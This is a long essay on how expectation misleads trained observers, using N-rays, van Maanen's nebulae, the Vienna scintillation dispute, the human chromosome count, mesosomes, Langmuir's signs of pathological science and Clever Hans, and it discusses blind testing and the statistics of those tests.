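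C. Schenck, a Canadian physicist, checked whether the apparatus could have produced Blondlot's figures. The rays came through a slit 5 millimetres wide, 14 centimetres from the lamp, so each beam spread over about 2 degrees. Blondlot had distinguished some beams only 1.5 degrees apart, which would have overlapped. A lens could have sharpened them, but Blondlot mentioned none. Martins reports that Blondlot never answered the objection. The measurements agreed too well to be random, and Blondlot most likely found each beam where earlier readings and the laws of optics had led him to expect it.

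### Counting the papers and the believers

*Comptes rendus*, the Paris Academy of Sciences' weekly journal of short reports, carried four papers on N-rays in the first half of 1903. It carried 54 in the first half of 1904 (53 by Martins's count of the index) and none in 1905.

Augustin Charpentier, a professor of medical physics at Nancy, wrote more papers on N-rays than anyone else. In December 1903 he reported that the human body emits them, most strongly from the muscles and nerves. He used a spot of phosphorescent material to trace nerves under the skin and the outline of the heart, and reported that different parts of the brain emitted more strongly during different activities. Critics suspected that body heat was brightening the material. *An Investigation of N-Rays*, by Ramsey and Haseman, describes how Charpentier in response chilled frogs until they were colder than his screen, and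 still saw the effect. This was a good control for heat, but not for Charpentier's knowledge of where the nerves and the heart were. Jean Becquerel, whose father had discovered radioactivity, made the stranger claim that metals give off fewer N-rays under chloroform or ether.

Accounts of the affair disagree about its size. The American Physical Society's page *September 1904* mentions hundreds of papers, 26 of them by Blondlot, while MIT Libraries' *Year 44* (2011) credits him with 23 articles and a book. The French psychologist Henri Piéron counted 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906, according to The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907). A survey by G. F. Stradling, which Martins tabulates month by month, comes to 171:

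| Period | Papers for N-rays | Papers against |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1903 | 7 | 0 |
| July–December 1903 | 8 | 3 |
| January–June 1904 | 78 | 24 |
| July–December 1904 | 22 | 7 |
| January–June 1905 | 2 | 13 |
| July 1905–January 1906 | 5 | 2 |

The two detailed counts nearly agree, so "hundreds" is an exaggeration. More than a quarter of the papers in Stradling's survey were hostile. The counts of Blondlot's own papers probably differ because some include his letters and his papers on related subjects.

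The number of believers depends on who counts as one. Martins names nineteen authors for the *Comptes rendus* papers of early 1904. The seven who worked in Nancy wrote about three-fifths of the papers. Many more people accepted the rays without publishing anything. In March 1904, Blondlot claimed he had met only three or four people who had tried to see the effects and could not. But when the magazine *Revue scientifique* polled scientists at the end of that year, Martins finds only eight researchers in the field, including Blondlot, who firmly stood by the rays. Several others said they believed in them because they trusted Blondlot.

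### People who saw nothing

Few people outside France could see the rays. At a meeting in Berlin in September 1903, four German physicists said they had tried and failed to repeat the experiments. One of them, Heinrich Rubens, an authority on infrared radiation, had spent a long time trying and had written to Blondlot for advice.

Ramsey and Haseman, two American physicists, thought for a while that they had detected N-rays. They hung a lead screen on cords and swung it silently in and out of the path of the rays. When the lead was in the way, the spark dimmed, just as Blondlot had described. After they rearranged the apparatus slightly, the spark brightened instead. They eventually found that the weight of the swinging screen was tilting the table, which altered the device that powered the spark, so the dimming was real but had nothing to do with N-rays. After months of work they had no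 positive result, yet they could not believe that men as eminent as Blondlot, Charpentier and Becquerel would have published something they were not certain of.

In Messina, Enrico Salvioni at first assumed that N-rays were real. He moved a phosphorescent detector along the line behind a quartz lens and noted where it brightened, since each bright point should mark the focus of one kind of N-ray. At first he found a few points, in fairly regular positions. When he moved the detector more carefully, in steps of tenths of a millimetre, he found 50 or 60 within 20 centimetres. A finer search should make real foci clearer, but it shouldn't keep adding new ones. Salvioni came to suspect that he was producing the bright points himself.

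Supporters of the rays explained such failures in several ways. Blondlot wrote in November 1903 that some people see the effect at once, while others need practice. He later said that the observer must stay passive, avoid tobacco smoke and keep as quiet as possible, and that some people never succeed. According to The Spectator, some French scientists suggested that fog had dulled British senses and beer had dulled German ones.

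Apart from the fog and beer, these explanations are not absurd, because practice does help people see faint things. But they make failures worthless as evidence, so only successes count. A *blind test* avoids this problem by having the people who say they can see the effect look for it in their own laboratory, without knowing what they should see.

### Wood's afternoon in Nancy

Robert Wood, an American specialist in optics, ran several such tests on Blondlot and an assistant in September 1904, after Rubens encouraged him to visit. Wood described the visit in a letter to *Nature* on 29 September, which Hines reprints in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. He did not name the laboratory, but everyone in the field knew which one he meant. He admitted arriving with doubts, and he stayed a little over three hours.

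His hosts first showed Wood the spark, which was supposed to dim whenever a hand blocked the rays. He saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then proposed that they watch the screen and call out when he put his hand in the way. They never got it right. They announced changes while his hand was still, and when he moved it, the changes they called out bore no relation to its movements.

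They next showed Wood the prism, which they said bent the rays and spread them into a spectrum. They said they could detect a difference in brightness over less than a tenth of a millimetre by moving a phosphorescent strip across the spectrum with a fine screw. This surprised Wood because the slit that formed the beam was 2 or 3 millimetres wide, but they told him it was one of the astonishing properties of the rays. In the dark, Wood removed the prism, without which the apparatus could not bend a beam or produce a spectrum. He reports that this did not seem to affect the positions of the bright and dark points at all.

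Wood then set the prism with its edge pointing left or right and asked which way it pointed. Neither Blondlot nor the assistant gave a correct answer in any of three trials, and they said they were tired.

The last tests involved a large steel file, since hardened steel was thought to emit N-rays. Bringing the file near a card of luminous spots was supposed to make the spots sharper. Wood held the file behind his back and moved his arm slightly towards the card and away again, and his host described the same changes as before. Finally, the host said he could read a dimly lit clock only when he held the file near his eyes. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the host found the clock just as easy to read.

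These last two tests are weaker than they look. By then Charpentier had reported that muscles emit N-rays, so a believer could have argued that Wood's arm was affecting the spots and that the hand holding the piece of wood was affecting the eye. Wood also says that the gaslight in the room with the clock made proper blank trials impossible, although he insists that the observer did not know about the substitution. A believer could not explain away the prism tests like this, because nothing in Blondlot's theory would bend a beam when the prism was gone.

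### How much three wrong answers prove

The test of the prism's direction is the only one for which Wood gives a number of trials. Someone who is guessing has an even chance of being wrong each time, so the probability of three wrong answers is

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

For an observer who is right 95 per cent of the time, it is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

The result is therefore a thousand times more probable if the observers were guessing than if they could see the direction nearly every time. Blondlot should have found it easy to tell left from right, because he had published the angles of these beams to a fraction of a degree.

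The result is much weaker evidence against a weaker ability. An observer who is right 60 per cent of the time will fail all three trials about once in 16 attempts, and a guesser will do so once in eight, so three trials can't distinguish between them. Three right answers wouldn't have supported Blondlot much either, because a guesser also gets those one time in eight. Two people gave wrong answers, but this may not strengthen the result, because they were in the same room and could have influenced each other.

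Tiredness is a poor explanation for the hand test, in which the observers reported changes that were not happening. It could have made them miss a faint effect, but they could still have said that they saw nothing.

Wood showed that, on that afternoon, the two people most practised at seeing N-rays gave the same reports whether or not the rays could have been there. This does not prove that N-rays did not exist, but it means that those reports were not evidence for them. Nearly all the other evidence consisted of reports of the same kind.

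### The photographs

The exception was a set of photographs. N-rays did not darken a photographic plate directly, so Blondlot photographed the spark with and without them. He mounted the plate in a sliding frame, so that the spark lit the left half in one position and the right half in the other. A lead screen attached to the frame blocked the rays in only one position. He slid the frame across every five seconds, timed by a metronome, until each half had received, for example, ten exposures. In all but one of about forty experiments, the image was stronger on the half exposed with N-rays. Blondlot blamed the one failure on a badly adjusted spark.

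This evidence persuaded the mathematician Henri Poincaré. He had visited Nancy and seen nothing, but he told the *Revue scientifique* that the photographs were clear and conclusive.

Wood, who had watched Blondlot make one of these photographs, estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25 per cent from moment to moment. That makes a single comparison unreliable, but random flicker would favour each half about equally often and could hardly produce 39 successes in 40. Wood's better objection was that the person moving the frame knew which half ought to come out stronger, and might unconsciously expose it for a fraction of a second longer each time. An extra half-second on each of ten 5-second exposures would give that half 55 seconds of light instead of 50, or 10 per cent more. If he also cut each exposure of the other half by half a second, the difference would be 22 per cent.

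Poincaré replied that errors of this sort could never produce such clear differences, and he may have been right, because Wood never demonstrated that timing was the cause. Burke, who tried the experiment and found no difference, suspected that the lead screen disturbed the spark electrically whenever it came close. Blondlot had already tested for electrical effects by comparing paper soaked in pure water, which blocked the rays, with paper soaked in salt water, which let them through, although both should have had the same electrical effect. Later in 1904 he wrapped the box around the spark in earthed aluminium foil and covered the apparatus with a zinc plate, but the two halves still came out different.

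These were competent controls for an electrical artefact, but the person timing the exposures still knew which result to expect. How dark a photographic plate turns depends on how long it is exposed as well as how bright the spark is. If the timing is biased, the photograph will be biased too, even though it looks objective. The same problem affects any instrument that a researcher adjusts by hand until it seems to be working, as Blondlot adjusted his spark until he could see it respond.

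Wood proposed removing the problem by having one person choose the screens and another expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place. The two screens would be made of sheet aluminium and look identical, but one would have wet paper sealed inside and the other dry paper. The person choosing would record which screen was used for each photograph, and would sometimes use the same one two or three times running. Wood suggested taking a dozen or more photographs. If the N-rays had no effect, someone sorting twelve plates into wet and dry by their darkness would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting them all right.

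### The sealed boxes

Piéron, a 23-year-old editor of the *Revue scientifique*, had also been pressing for a blind test. At a physiology congress in Belgium in September 1904, he challenged Charpentier's colleague Lambert to watch a screen and say when somebody brought a source of N-rays near it. Lambert declined, saying he was tired.

The magazine later offered Blondlot a simple test. It would seal pieces of hardened steel in some boxes and lead in others, all identical from the outside, and Blondlot or his assistants would say which boxes contained the steel. Blondlot refused in 1906. The Spectator quotes him as saying that the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial", and reports that he left everyone to form an opinion from their own experiments or from their confidence in other people's. Modern tests of interpretability methods that withhold the input from the investigator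 follow the same principle as the test he refused.

The excuse is hard to reconcile with what Blondlot had written earlier. In December 1903 he had said that bringing a knife blade near a patch of phosphorescent calcium sulphide was enough to make it brighter, and that the effect passed through an oak board 3 centimetres thick. The test with the boxes was no more difficult than that. His refusal doesn't show that he would have failed, but after three years of published measurements, he was no longer offering other physicists any way to check whether he was right.

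### What remains without Wood's word

Most people who have heard of N-rays know the story of the missing prism. In *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993), the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore objects that the story depends on Wood's word alone and grew as people retold it.

In his letter, Wood devotes part of one sentence to removing the prism, and doesn't say who took the readings afterwards or how many there were. In a talk by the chemist Irving Langmuir, known for his list of warning signs of bad science, Wood puts the prism in his pocket and Blondlot's repeated measurements match the earlier ones perfectly. The blog post *n rays* (2013) reprints this version, including the audience's laughter. In the American Physical Society's account, Blondlot insists that he still saw the same pattern. In Tes' *Historic Blunders*, the assistant catches Wood putting the prism back and then can't find any rays.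 Wood's letter includes none of these details. Hines dates the visit to 1903, although he reprints the letter with its correct date.

Martins goes further and asks whether Wood exaggerated, left out experiments that had worked or made things up. There is no particular sign that he did any of this, but he had made up his mind before he arrived, and he was the only witness to what he did in the dark. The reports of the hand, the file and the wrong answers about the prism also come from his account.

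Wood's letter can't have caused the collapse of the field, because it appeared at the end of September 1904, when publications had already fallen. Stradling's figures show ten papers in favour of N-rays in July, but only one in August and one in September. French scientists always published less in summer, but the *Comptes rendus* usually shrank by only about 40 per cent. Martins attributes the fall to several things, including the increasingly incredible claims, Piéron's articles and Salvioni's two papers.

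The case against N-rays is strong even without Wood's evidence. Schenck's objection relies only on the dimensions that Blondlot published, and Blondlot's refusal of the sealed boxes is documented. Salvioni had also done a test much like the prism test on himself. In a paper published in July 1904, two months before Wood's visit, he reported that after removing the lens, turning off the lamp and blocking the path with lead, he still saw bright and dark regions as he moved the detector.

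## Errors found by measuring again: nebulae, atoms, chromosomes and bacteria

When Blondlot saw a spark brighten, the change left no record for anyone else to examine, but another person can remeasure a photographic plate or microscope slide years later. New measurements exposed five well-known errors of the twentieth century, but only when they changed whatever had caused the error, though competent people had often checked the same results before and changed something else.

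### Nebulae that turned too fast

In the 1910s astronomers disagreed about spiral nebulae, the faint pinwheels of light we now call galaxies. Some thought they were huge systems of stars far outside the Milky Way, and others thought they were smaller objects inside it or nearby. Adriaan van Maanen, a Dutch astronomer at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, compared photographs from different years and found that several spirals seemed to be rotating. This looked like decisive evidence that they were not very distant, because the outer parts of a very distant nebula would have to move impossibly fast for its rotation to show in the photographs.

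Van Maanen was well qualified for the work. Berendzen and Shamieh, in *Maanen, Adriaan van*, rank him high as a measurer of stellar distances. He calculated the distances of hundreds of stars from tiny shifts in their positions. For the nebulae he used a stereocomparator, which let him switch rapidly between two photographs of the same object, according to Berry College. He lined up the foreground stars and measured how far points in the nebula had moved relative to them.

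In 1916 van Maanen published results for 87 points in the nebula M101. At 5 minutes of arc from the centre, they seemed to move by 0.02 seconds of arc a year. A circle of that radius has a circumference of 2π × 300 = 1,885 seconds of arc, so a full turn would take about 94,000 years. The speed this implies depends on the nebula's distance. At a million light years, it is about a tenth of the speed of light, and beyond about ten million light years it is faster than light. In a 1920 debate, his friend Harlow Shapley cited the rotations as proof that the spirals were relatively close.

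As a precaution, Van Maanen had a colleague, Seth Nicholson, measure half the points in M101, and he cited Nicholson's figures as corroboration. He later found similar motions in every spiral he studied. The American Institute of Physics' *Evidence that Supported Doubts that Spiral Nebulae are Separate Galaxies* gives the number of spirals as seven, while Berendzen and Shamieh give nine. All of them seemed to turn the same way relative to their arms. If the direction were random, seven nebulae would all agree only once in 64 times. Either the nebulae were rotating or a consistent error was pushing the measurements in one direction.

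Evidence against rotation built up over the next decade. The physicist James Jeans argued in 1923 that gravity could not produce such motions, according to a timeline by Berry College (2015). Van Maanen replied the same year that his telescope, photographs, instrument and method were not at fault. In 1924 Edwin Hubble, who also worked at Mount Wilson, found Cepheids, pulsating stars whose rate of pulsation indicates their true brightness, in the spirals M31 and M33. He used them to estimate that both nebulae were about a million light years away. In 1927 the Swedish astronomer Knut Lundmark measured van Maanen's own plates of M33 and found a rotation only a tenth as large. By then the rotations were very unlikely to be real, but nobody had shown what caused van Maanen's results.

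Hubble finally remeasured four of the nebulae himself, mostly using the same early plates as van Maanen. Hubble (1935), in *Angular Rotations of Spiral Nebulae*, compared the shifts he found with those that van Maanen's rates predicted, in thousandths of a millimetre on the plate:

| Nebula | Years between plates | Shift found | Shift predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| M81 | 15 | −2.0 | +16 |
| M51 | 23 | +1.5 | +16 |
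| M33 | 22 | 0.0 | +17 |
| M101 | 16.5 | +0.6 | +13 |

Hubble put the uncertainty of his measurements at about 2 of these units, so the predicted shifts were six to eight times his likely error. As a positive control, he also included stars already known to move, and found no sign of a serious error in his method. Nicholson measured one pair of the M81 plates, and Walter Baade, another colleague, measured both pairs for M51. Both agreed with Hubble. Nicholson was a shrewd choice because van Maanen had cited his figures in 1916.

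Since the two sets of measurements shared many plates, the error had to lie in the measuring. Nineteen years after he first reported the rotations, van Maanen conceded in a note printed directly after Hubble's that people should view them "with reserve", but he did not retract them.

Nobody has identified the cause of van Maanen's errors. The American Institute of Physics concludes that he saw what he expected to see, which is plausible but hard to prove. A University of Alabama astronomy page credits him with following all the rules for eliminating subjective effects. Van Maanen also analysed Mount Wilson's measurements of the Sun's general magnetic field, and found a strength of about 50 gauss, later revised to about 20, when the true value is nearer 1. Berendzen and Shamieh report that a later computer analysis of those plates found systematic errors there too. This suggests that the errors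 came from the way he measured very faint differences, whether or not he was hoping for a particular answer.

Spirals do rotate, but much too slowly for van Maanen's plates to show it. Brunthaler, Reid and colleagues, in *The Geometric Distance and Proper Motion of the Triangulum Galaxy (M33)*, used a continent-wide network of radio telescopes to follow two natural radio sources on opposite sides of M33 between 2001 and 2004. The sources moved relative to each other by about 31 millionths of a second of arc a year, give or take 4. Van Maanen had claimed about 20 thousandths for the same nebula, according to Reid, Brunthaler and colleagues (2009), in *Motions of Galaxies in the Local Group and Beyond*. His figure is some 650 times the modern one. The modern figure also agrees with the rate predicted from the speed of M33's gas and the distance measured using its Cepheid stars, about 28 millionths,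 while van Maanen's failed this check.

### Counting flashes in Vienna and New York

Hubble could go back to van Maanen's plates because they had survived, but physicists who counted scintillations in the 1920s had no such record. Scintillations are the faint flashes that particles make when they hit a screen coated with zinc sulphide, and an observer in a dark room counted them through a microscope. The physicists were studying alpha particles, the fast helium nuclei that some radioactive substances give off. An alpha particle can break up, or disintegrate, a light atom by knocking a hydrogen nucleus out of it.

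Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge and the Institute for Radium Research in Vienna disagreed about which elements disintegrated. In *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch α-Partikeln* (April 1927), the Vienna physicists Gerhard Kirsch and Hans Pettersson admitted to considerable contradictions between the two laboratories' results. A companion paper from the same day, Pettersson (1927), reported more evidence that carbon disintegrates, which Cambridge disputed.

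That December, Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna. *The Radioactivists* (Hughes, 1993) dates the counting trials to the 12th. Chadwick left the apparatus as it was but decided the order of the runs himself, and he didn't tell the counters what to expect. The extra particles disappeared from the counts. The counters would still have seen real flashes without knowing when to expect them.

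*Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Vienna, 1910-1938* (Rentetzi, 2003) gives reasons to doubt that the women who counted the flashes were assistants reporting what their superiors wanted. A third of the institute's researchers were women, and they published at about the same rate as the men. Deference isn't needed to explain the counts, since an observer who knows that a flash is due may count a doubtful glimmer that she would otherwise ignore.

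The dispute, which had begun in the early 1920s, did not end with Chadwick's visit. As late as 1930 the Vienna group maintained that other laboratories had confirmed many of its results. Both sides put their hopes in electrical counters, but these had problems too. Walther Bothe in Berlin had used one to get results that contradicted Vienna's, and Lise Meitner questioned how he had calibrated it. In Cambridge, Hugh Webster spent about eight months on a newer type of counter and made little progress. His tubes behaved differently from one another, and at first he had to count the twitches of an electrometer by eye, which strained his eyes much as the flashes had. Counters eventually removed the need to judge flashes, but researchers first had to learn when the counters were reliable.

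A few years later, counting flashes misled another laboratory, and this time the visitor described the test in detail. At Columbia University, Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes sent alpha particles and electrons along the same path. They reported that about 80 per cent of the alpha particles captured an electron whenever the voltage driving the electrons had one of about a dozen values, each covering a range only a hundredth of a volt wide. These values closely matched Niels Bohr's theory of the atom.

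Irving Langmuir told the story in a 1953 talk, published as Langmuir (1968), *Pathological Science*, which also included his version of the missing prism. He and his colleagues at General Electric asked Davis how anyone could have searched for such narrow peaks. There are 57,000 steps of a hundredth of a volt between 330 and 900 volts, so at two minutes per count, a single pass would take 1,900 hours. Davis said that they had found early on that the peaks agreed with Bohr's theory, so they knew where to look.

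Langmuir then visited the laboratory, on 23 April 1930 according to Hughes. Barnes counted flashes while an assistant named Hull set the voltage. Langmuir gave Hull a list of when to switch it on and off, and Barnes's counts matched the list. Then Langmuir realised that Hull sat back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, because he had nothing to adjust, and that Barnes could see him do it. He whispered to Hull to switch between 325 and 320 volts instead, and to adjust both settings with equal care. About half of Barnes's next twelve readings were right, as expected from guessing.

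The first version of the test was therefore not blind, and it had seemed to confirm an effect that didn't exist. Barnes blamed gas in the tube. Davis refused to believe the result and presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences. In 1931 the two men reported that they could not reproduce the effect, and suggested that "external suggestion or auto-suggestion" might have influenced the counts.

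### Forty-eight chromosomes

Chromosomes are the packages of DNA in a cell's nucleus. In the 1920s the American zoologist Theophilus Painter counted human chromosomes in thin slices of testis, where many cells are dividing and the chromosomes are compact enough to see. He drew them with a camera lucida, a device for tracing the microscope image, and arrived at 48. The correct number is 46, but Harper (2006), in *The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956*, notes that 48 remained the accepted figure for more than 30 years.

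In Painter's slices the chromosomes lay on top of one another, so he had to decide where one ended and the next began. The overlap would make counts vary, but it wouldn't explain why people kept settling on the same wrong number. *Painter karyotype* (Carr, 2020) suggests that one pair of chromosomes has a narrow place that makes each member look like two chromosomes end to end. If that is right, any careful observer with similar slides would count 24 pairs instead of 23.

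According to Memorial University, a better way to prepare the cells was found by accident in 1952, when a technician in the laboratory of the geneticist T. C. Hsu washed cells in distilled water instead of salt solution. The cells swelled and the chromosomes drifted apart. Hsu could now see them far more clearly than Painter had, yet he still reported 48. Poor slides are an unlikely explanation, and the accepted number probably influenced his count. Harper mentions both the need for several technical advances and the power of earlier conclusions as causes.

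Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Lund, Sweden, modified Hsu's method further. They used lung cells from human embryos and colchicine, a drug that halts cell division at the stage when chromosomes are most compact. Tjio and Levan (1956) published the count of 46 in *The Chromosome Number of Man*. They based it on about 250 cells, according to Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes*. Once the chromosomes lay apart, other laboratories could count them with little room for interpretation.

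Others doubted Painter's count of 48 chromosomes before Tjio and Levan did. Genetics Unzipped reports that researchers who had looked at liver cells from embryos were already convinced that the count was wrong. They decided not to publish and told Levan instead.

### A structure made by the fixative

Unlike the chromosomes, which were real but miscounted, mesosomes were produced by preparing certain bacteria for the electron microscope. They looked like small bags formed by folds in the cell membrane. WordDisk's *Mesosome* dates the first sighting to 1953, when George Chapman and James Hillier called them "peripheral bodies". During the 1960s biologists proposed several functions for them.

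A conventional electron microscope can't image living cells because the specimen sits in a vacuum. Microscopists therefore fixed the bacteria in place with chemicals, removed the water, embedded them in plastic and cut them into thin slices. The chemicals deformed the membrane and produced the bags known as mesosomes. When researchers instead froze bacteria very quickly without fixing them, the mesosomes largely disappeared. *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003) places the retraction in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so the error lasted about 25 years.

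Philosophers of science have argued about this episode because it seems to undermine robustness, the common rule that a result is probably real if several different methods support it. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that mesosomes are a counterexample. For fifteen years, microscopists had prepared bacteria in various ways and wrongly read the pictures as evidence for mesosomes. Sylvia Culp defended the rule in a reply, *Defending Robustness*.

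The disagreement is about what counts as a different method. If every preparation begins with chemical fixation, varying the stain or the embedding plastic does not make the results independent of the fixation, no matter how many preparations are compared. Defining a different method this way keeps the rule valid but makes it harder to use, because people often learn which step mattered only after the error is found.

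### The Golgi apparatus

People who suspect an artefact are sometimes wrong. In 1898 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi treated nerve cells with a silver stain and saw a fine dark network inside them. Other researchers found something similar in many kinds of cell. Critics replied that the fixing chemicals or the metal had created it. Their suspicion was reasonable, because metal can settle where there is no structure and observers often failed to find the network in living cells. Natural History's *Scrutinizing the Microcosm* described a fifty-year controversy in which some investigators still bitterly insisted that all the evidence was artefact.

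Electron microscopy changed most people's minds in the mid-1950s. Several groups looked at many types of cell and saw a stack of curved, smooth membranes surrounded by small bubbles, in the same place where silver staining had shown the network. The specimens contained no silver stain, so a silver deposit could not explain the pictures.

The pictures could still have contained artefacts, because the cells had gone through chemical fixation, which was producing mesosomes in bacteria at the time. Stronger evidence came later, when biochemists separated the membranes from broken cells and found that they contained characteristic enzymes. Cell biologists now know that the Golgi apparatus modifies proteins and sorts them for delivery. *The Golgi apparatus* (1998), a centenary review, mentions controversies that are still open, but they concern how the apparatus is organised and what it does.

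The Golgi apparatus still appeared when researchers changed their methods to remove the suspected cause, and the other structure did not. A critic in the mid-1950s could not have told the two apart by asking whether a preparation might have created them, because the answer was yes for both.

### Langmuir's signs of "pathological science"

Langmuir thought that cases like Davis and Barnes's had a recognisable pattern. By "pathological science" he meant honest work in which people fool themselves, often at the limit of what they can perceive, and he listed six signs of it. Most of them also fit at least one sound result:

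| Langmuir's sign | A false result that fits | A sound result that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is barely detectable, and making it stronger hardly changes the effect | Davis and Barnes's captures, which did not depend on the number of electrons | Effects that level off, such as a saturated detector |
| The effect stays near the limit of detection, or needs very many measurements | The disputed flashes in Vienna | The true rotation of M33 |
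| Claims of great accuracy | Davis and Barnes's voltages, to a hundredth of a volt | The motion in M33, to a few millionths of a second of arc a year |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Davis's idea that electrons need not be present for a particle to capture them | Separate galaxies, as some astronomers saw them in 1920 |
| Excuses made up on the spot | Barnes's gas in the tube | Early explanations for Geiger counters that would not work |
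| Support rises to about half, then fades away | N-rays, at least roughly | None, although the long split over the Golgi apparatus looked similar at first |

Geiger counters detected radiation and became standard equipment, but early ones behaved much as a sceptic would expect a bogus instrument to behave. Hughes quotes the Cambridge physicist Patrick Blackett's recollection that to make one work "you had to spit on the wire on some Friday evening in Lent". A visitor who saw only the failures and the excuses might have concluded that the counters didn't detect anything.

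Langmuir's list also misses some errors. The count of 48 chromosomes involved no strange theory and no barely visible effect. Its supporters seldom had to make excuses because hardly anyone publicly disagreed, and support for it didn't peak at half. Mesosomes were clearly visible in micrographs and fitted easily into ordinary biology. Van Maanen's case matches the list a little better, since Berendzen and Shamieh place his measurements at the limits of his equipment. But he answered critics with checks, and his results supported the then-respectable idea that spiral nebulae were nearby. The list fits Davis and Barnes very well because Langmuir drew it up partly from their case.

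His first sign is the most useful because it suggests an experiment. If a cause is real, strengthening it should usually make the effect predictably larger. Davis told Langmuir that the captures did not depend on the density of electrons and continued even when the filament supplying the electrons was at room temperature. If a nebula is rotating, doubling the time between photographs should double the shift. Hubble compared pairs of plates taken up to 23 years apart and still found no rotation.

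A real effect can fail this test if it has reached a ceiling, above which more of the cause makes no difference. The test would have been hard to apply to the chromosome count. For mesosomes, the natural version is to vary the fixation, the suspected source of the artefact. If stronger fixation produces more mesosomes, it is probably making them.

Langmuir's list doesn't include failure in a blind test, even though he used a blind test to show that the captures at Columbia were not real. Such a failure separates false results from true ones better than most of his signs, because an observer can detect a real effect without being told when it is present. But a pass counts only if the test is truly blind, as the incident with Hull's chair showed.

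Langmuir described a case that is harder to explain. Fred Allison in Alabama claimed that he could identify substances in very dilute solutions from tiny delays in how light passing through them responded to a magnetic field. The method had seemed to reveal several new elements. According to Langmuir, colleagues secretly labelled twenty or thirty solutions, and Allison identified every one. Yet the chemist Wendell Latimer, who used the method to report tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that does exist, could never repeat his own experiments afterwards. Luck is not a good explanation for Allison's success, because even with only two possible answers for each solution, a guesser would get twenty right about once in a million attempts. Allison may somehow have learned what the solutions were, or the story may have changed before it reached Langmuir, who was not there. The effect could also have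 been real, but that is hard to reconcile with the failures to repeat it.

Blinding also doesn't guard against artefacts in the specimen. A microscopist who had never heard of mesosomes would still have seen bags in the pictures. Researchers had to prepare the bacteria differently to catch that error.

### The errors nobody exposed

Langmuir chose his signs by looking at failures, and failures alone can't show how well a sign distinguishes them from discoveries. Suppose that eight in ten false claims need very many measurements, and so do six in ten true ones. The sign then multiplies the odds that a claim is false by only 8/6, or about 1.3. Calculating this requires knowing how common the sign is among true claims, but people seldom write histories of difficult measurements that turned out to be right.

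A similar problem arises in estimating how often scientists make such errors, because we know only about the ones somebody exposed. Five exposed errors could be half of the total or one per cent of it. The exposed errors are probably also unusual, because people mostly recheck results that matter to them or that conflict with something else. Van Maanen's rotations contradicted Hubble's distances, and Hubble worked at the same observatory with access to the plates. The wrong chromosome number affected very little that biologists wanted to do before the 1950s. It lasted more than a decade longer than the rotations, and some of the people who had counted differently never published their doubts.

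## Experiments on how expectation changes what trained observers record

Unlike case histories, experiments can measure how often expectation misleads people, and by how much. Researchers give observers different expectations about the same thing, or hide the expected answer from some of them, and compare what the observers record. Wood's tests in Nancy used this approach with two people on one afternoon.

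Expectation can change how an observer handles a subject, so that the subject actually behaves as expected. It can also change what the observer sees, or what they write down when a case is doubtful. These effects need different remedies. Hiding the expected answer from the scorer prevents biased scoring but not biased handling, because the handling changes the behavior itself and the scorer records it accurately.

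### A horse that gave the right answers

In 1904 crowds came to a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. He appeared to read, count, add and know the calendar. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes asking each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. For the sums, Hans's trainer, von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could know the total.

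| Task | Right when the questioner did not know | Right when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 4 of 49 | 41 of 42 |
| Finding a named word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans needed someone present who knew the answer, though it didn't have to be the questioner. He gave the right weekday for 4 out of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was present, turned out to know the weekdays for those 4.

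Tests with large blinders showed that Hans was getting help by sight. He was right in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, and in 6 per cent of the 35 in which he certainly did not. An earlier pair of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of the 108 trials with them, nobody could tell whether he had peered round the edge. He was right in 72 per cent of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which brought the total for that group to 34 right answers out of 64.

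Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Nobody was cheating, and Pfungst had been making the movements himself without knowing it. He could still make them involuntarily after discovering them.

Von Osten had tested a different theory, that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance with lined ear-muffs, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he used a barrier that he thought too weak to work, such as thinner muffs, all 28 were right. The theory was false, even though the experiment had an intervention, a control and a nearly perfect result. Von Osten knew what ought to happen in each trial, and Hans took his cue from him. When Pfungst repeated the tests,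 Hans gave some right answers even with the supposed sound blocked.

Part of Pfungst's own evidence was also weak. To check that the head movement came before the horse's reaction, he had one observer time the questioner and another time the horse. In the first round with von Osten, all eight of the psychologist Carl Stumpf's readings were in the wrong order. The second round went better, and Pfungst took it as the true standard because the observers had practised. But practice can also increase errors, as it did when the Greenwich schoolboys found more canals on a disc that had none.

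He could also make the movements on purpose, so he didn't have to rely on the stopwatches. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort went the same way.

Everyone had counted the taps correctly. Expectation changed the questioner's behaviour, which changed the horse's. A scorer who knew nothing about the questions would have recorded the same taps, so the questioner, not the scorer, needed to be blinded.

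### Rats with an invented pedigree

The American psychologist Robert Rosenthal deliberately gave observers different expectations in an experiment he published with K. L. Fode in 1963. He gave 12 psychology students five laboratory rats each to train to run a maze. He told six students that their rats had been bred for brightness in mazes, and the other six that their rats would probably do badly for genetic reasons. In fact, all the rats were of the same strain. Students who believed their rats were bright recorded better performances, according to *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015).

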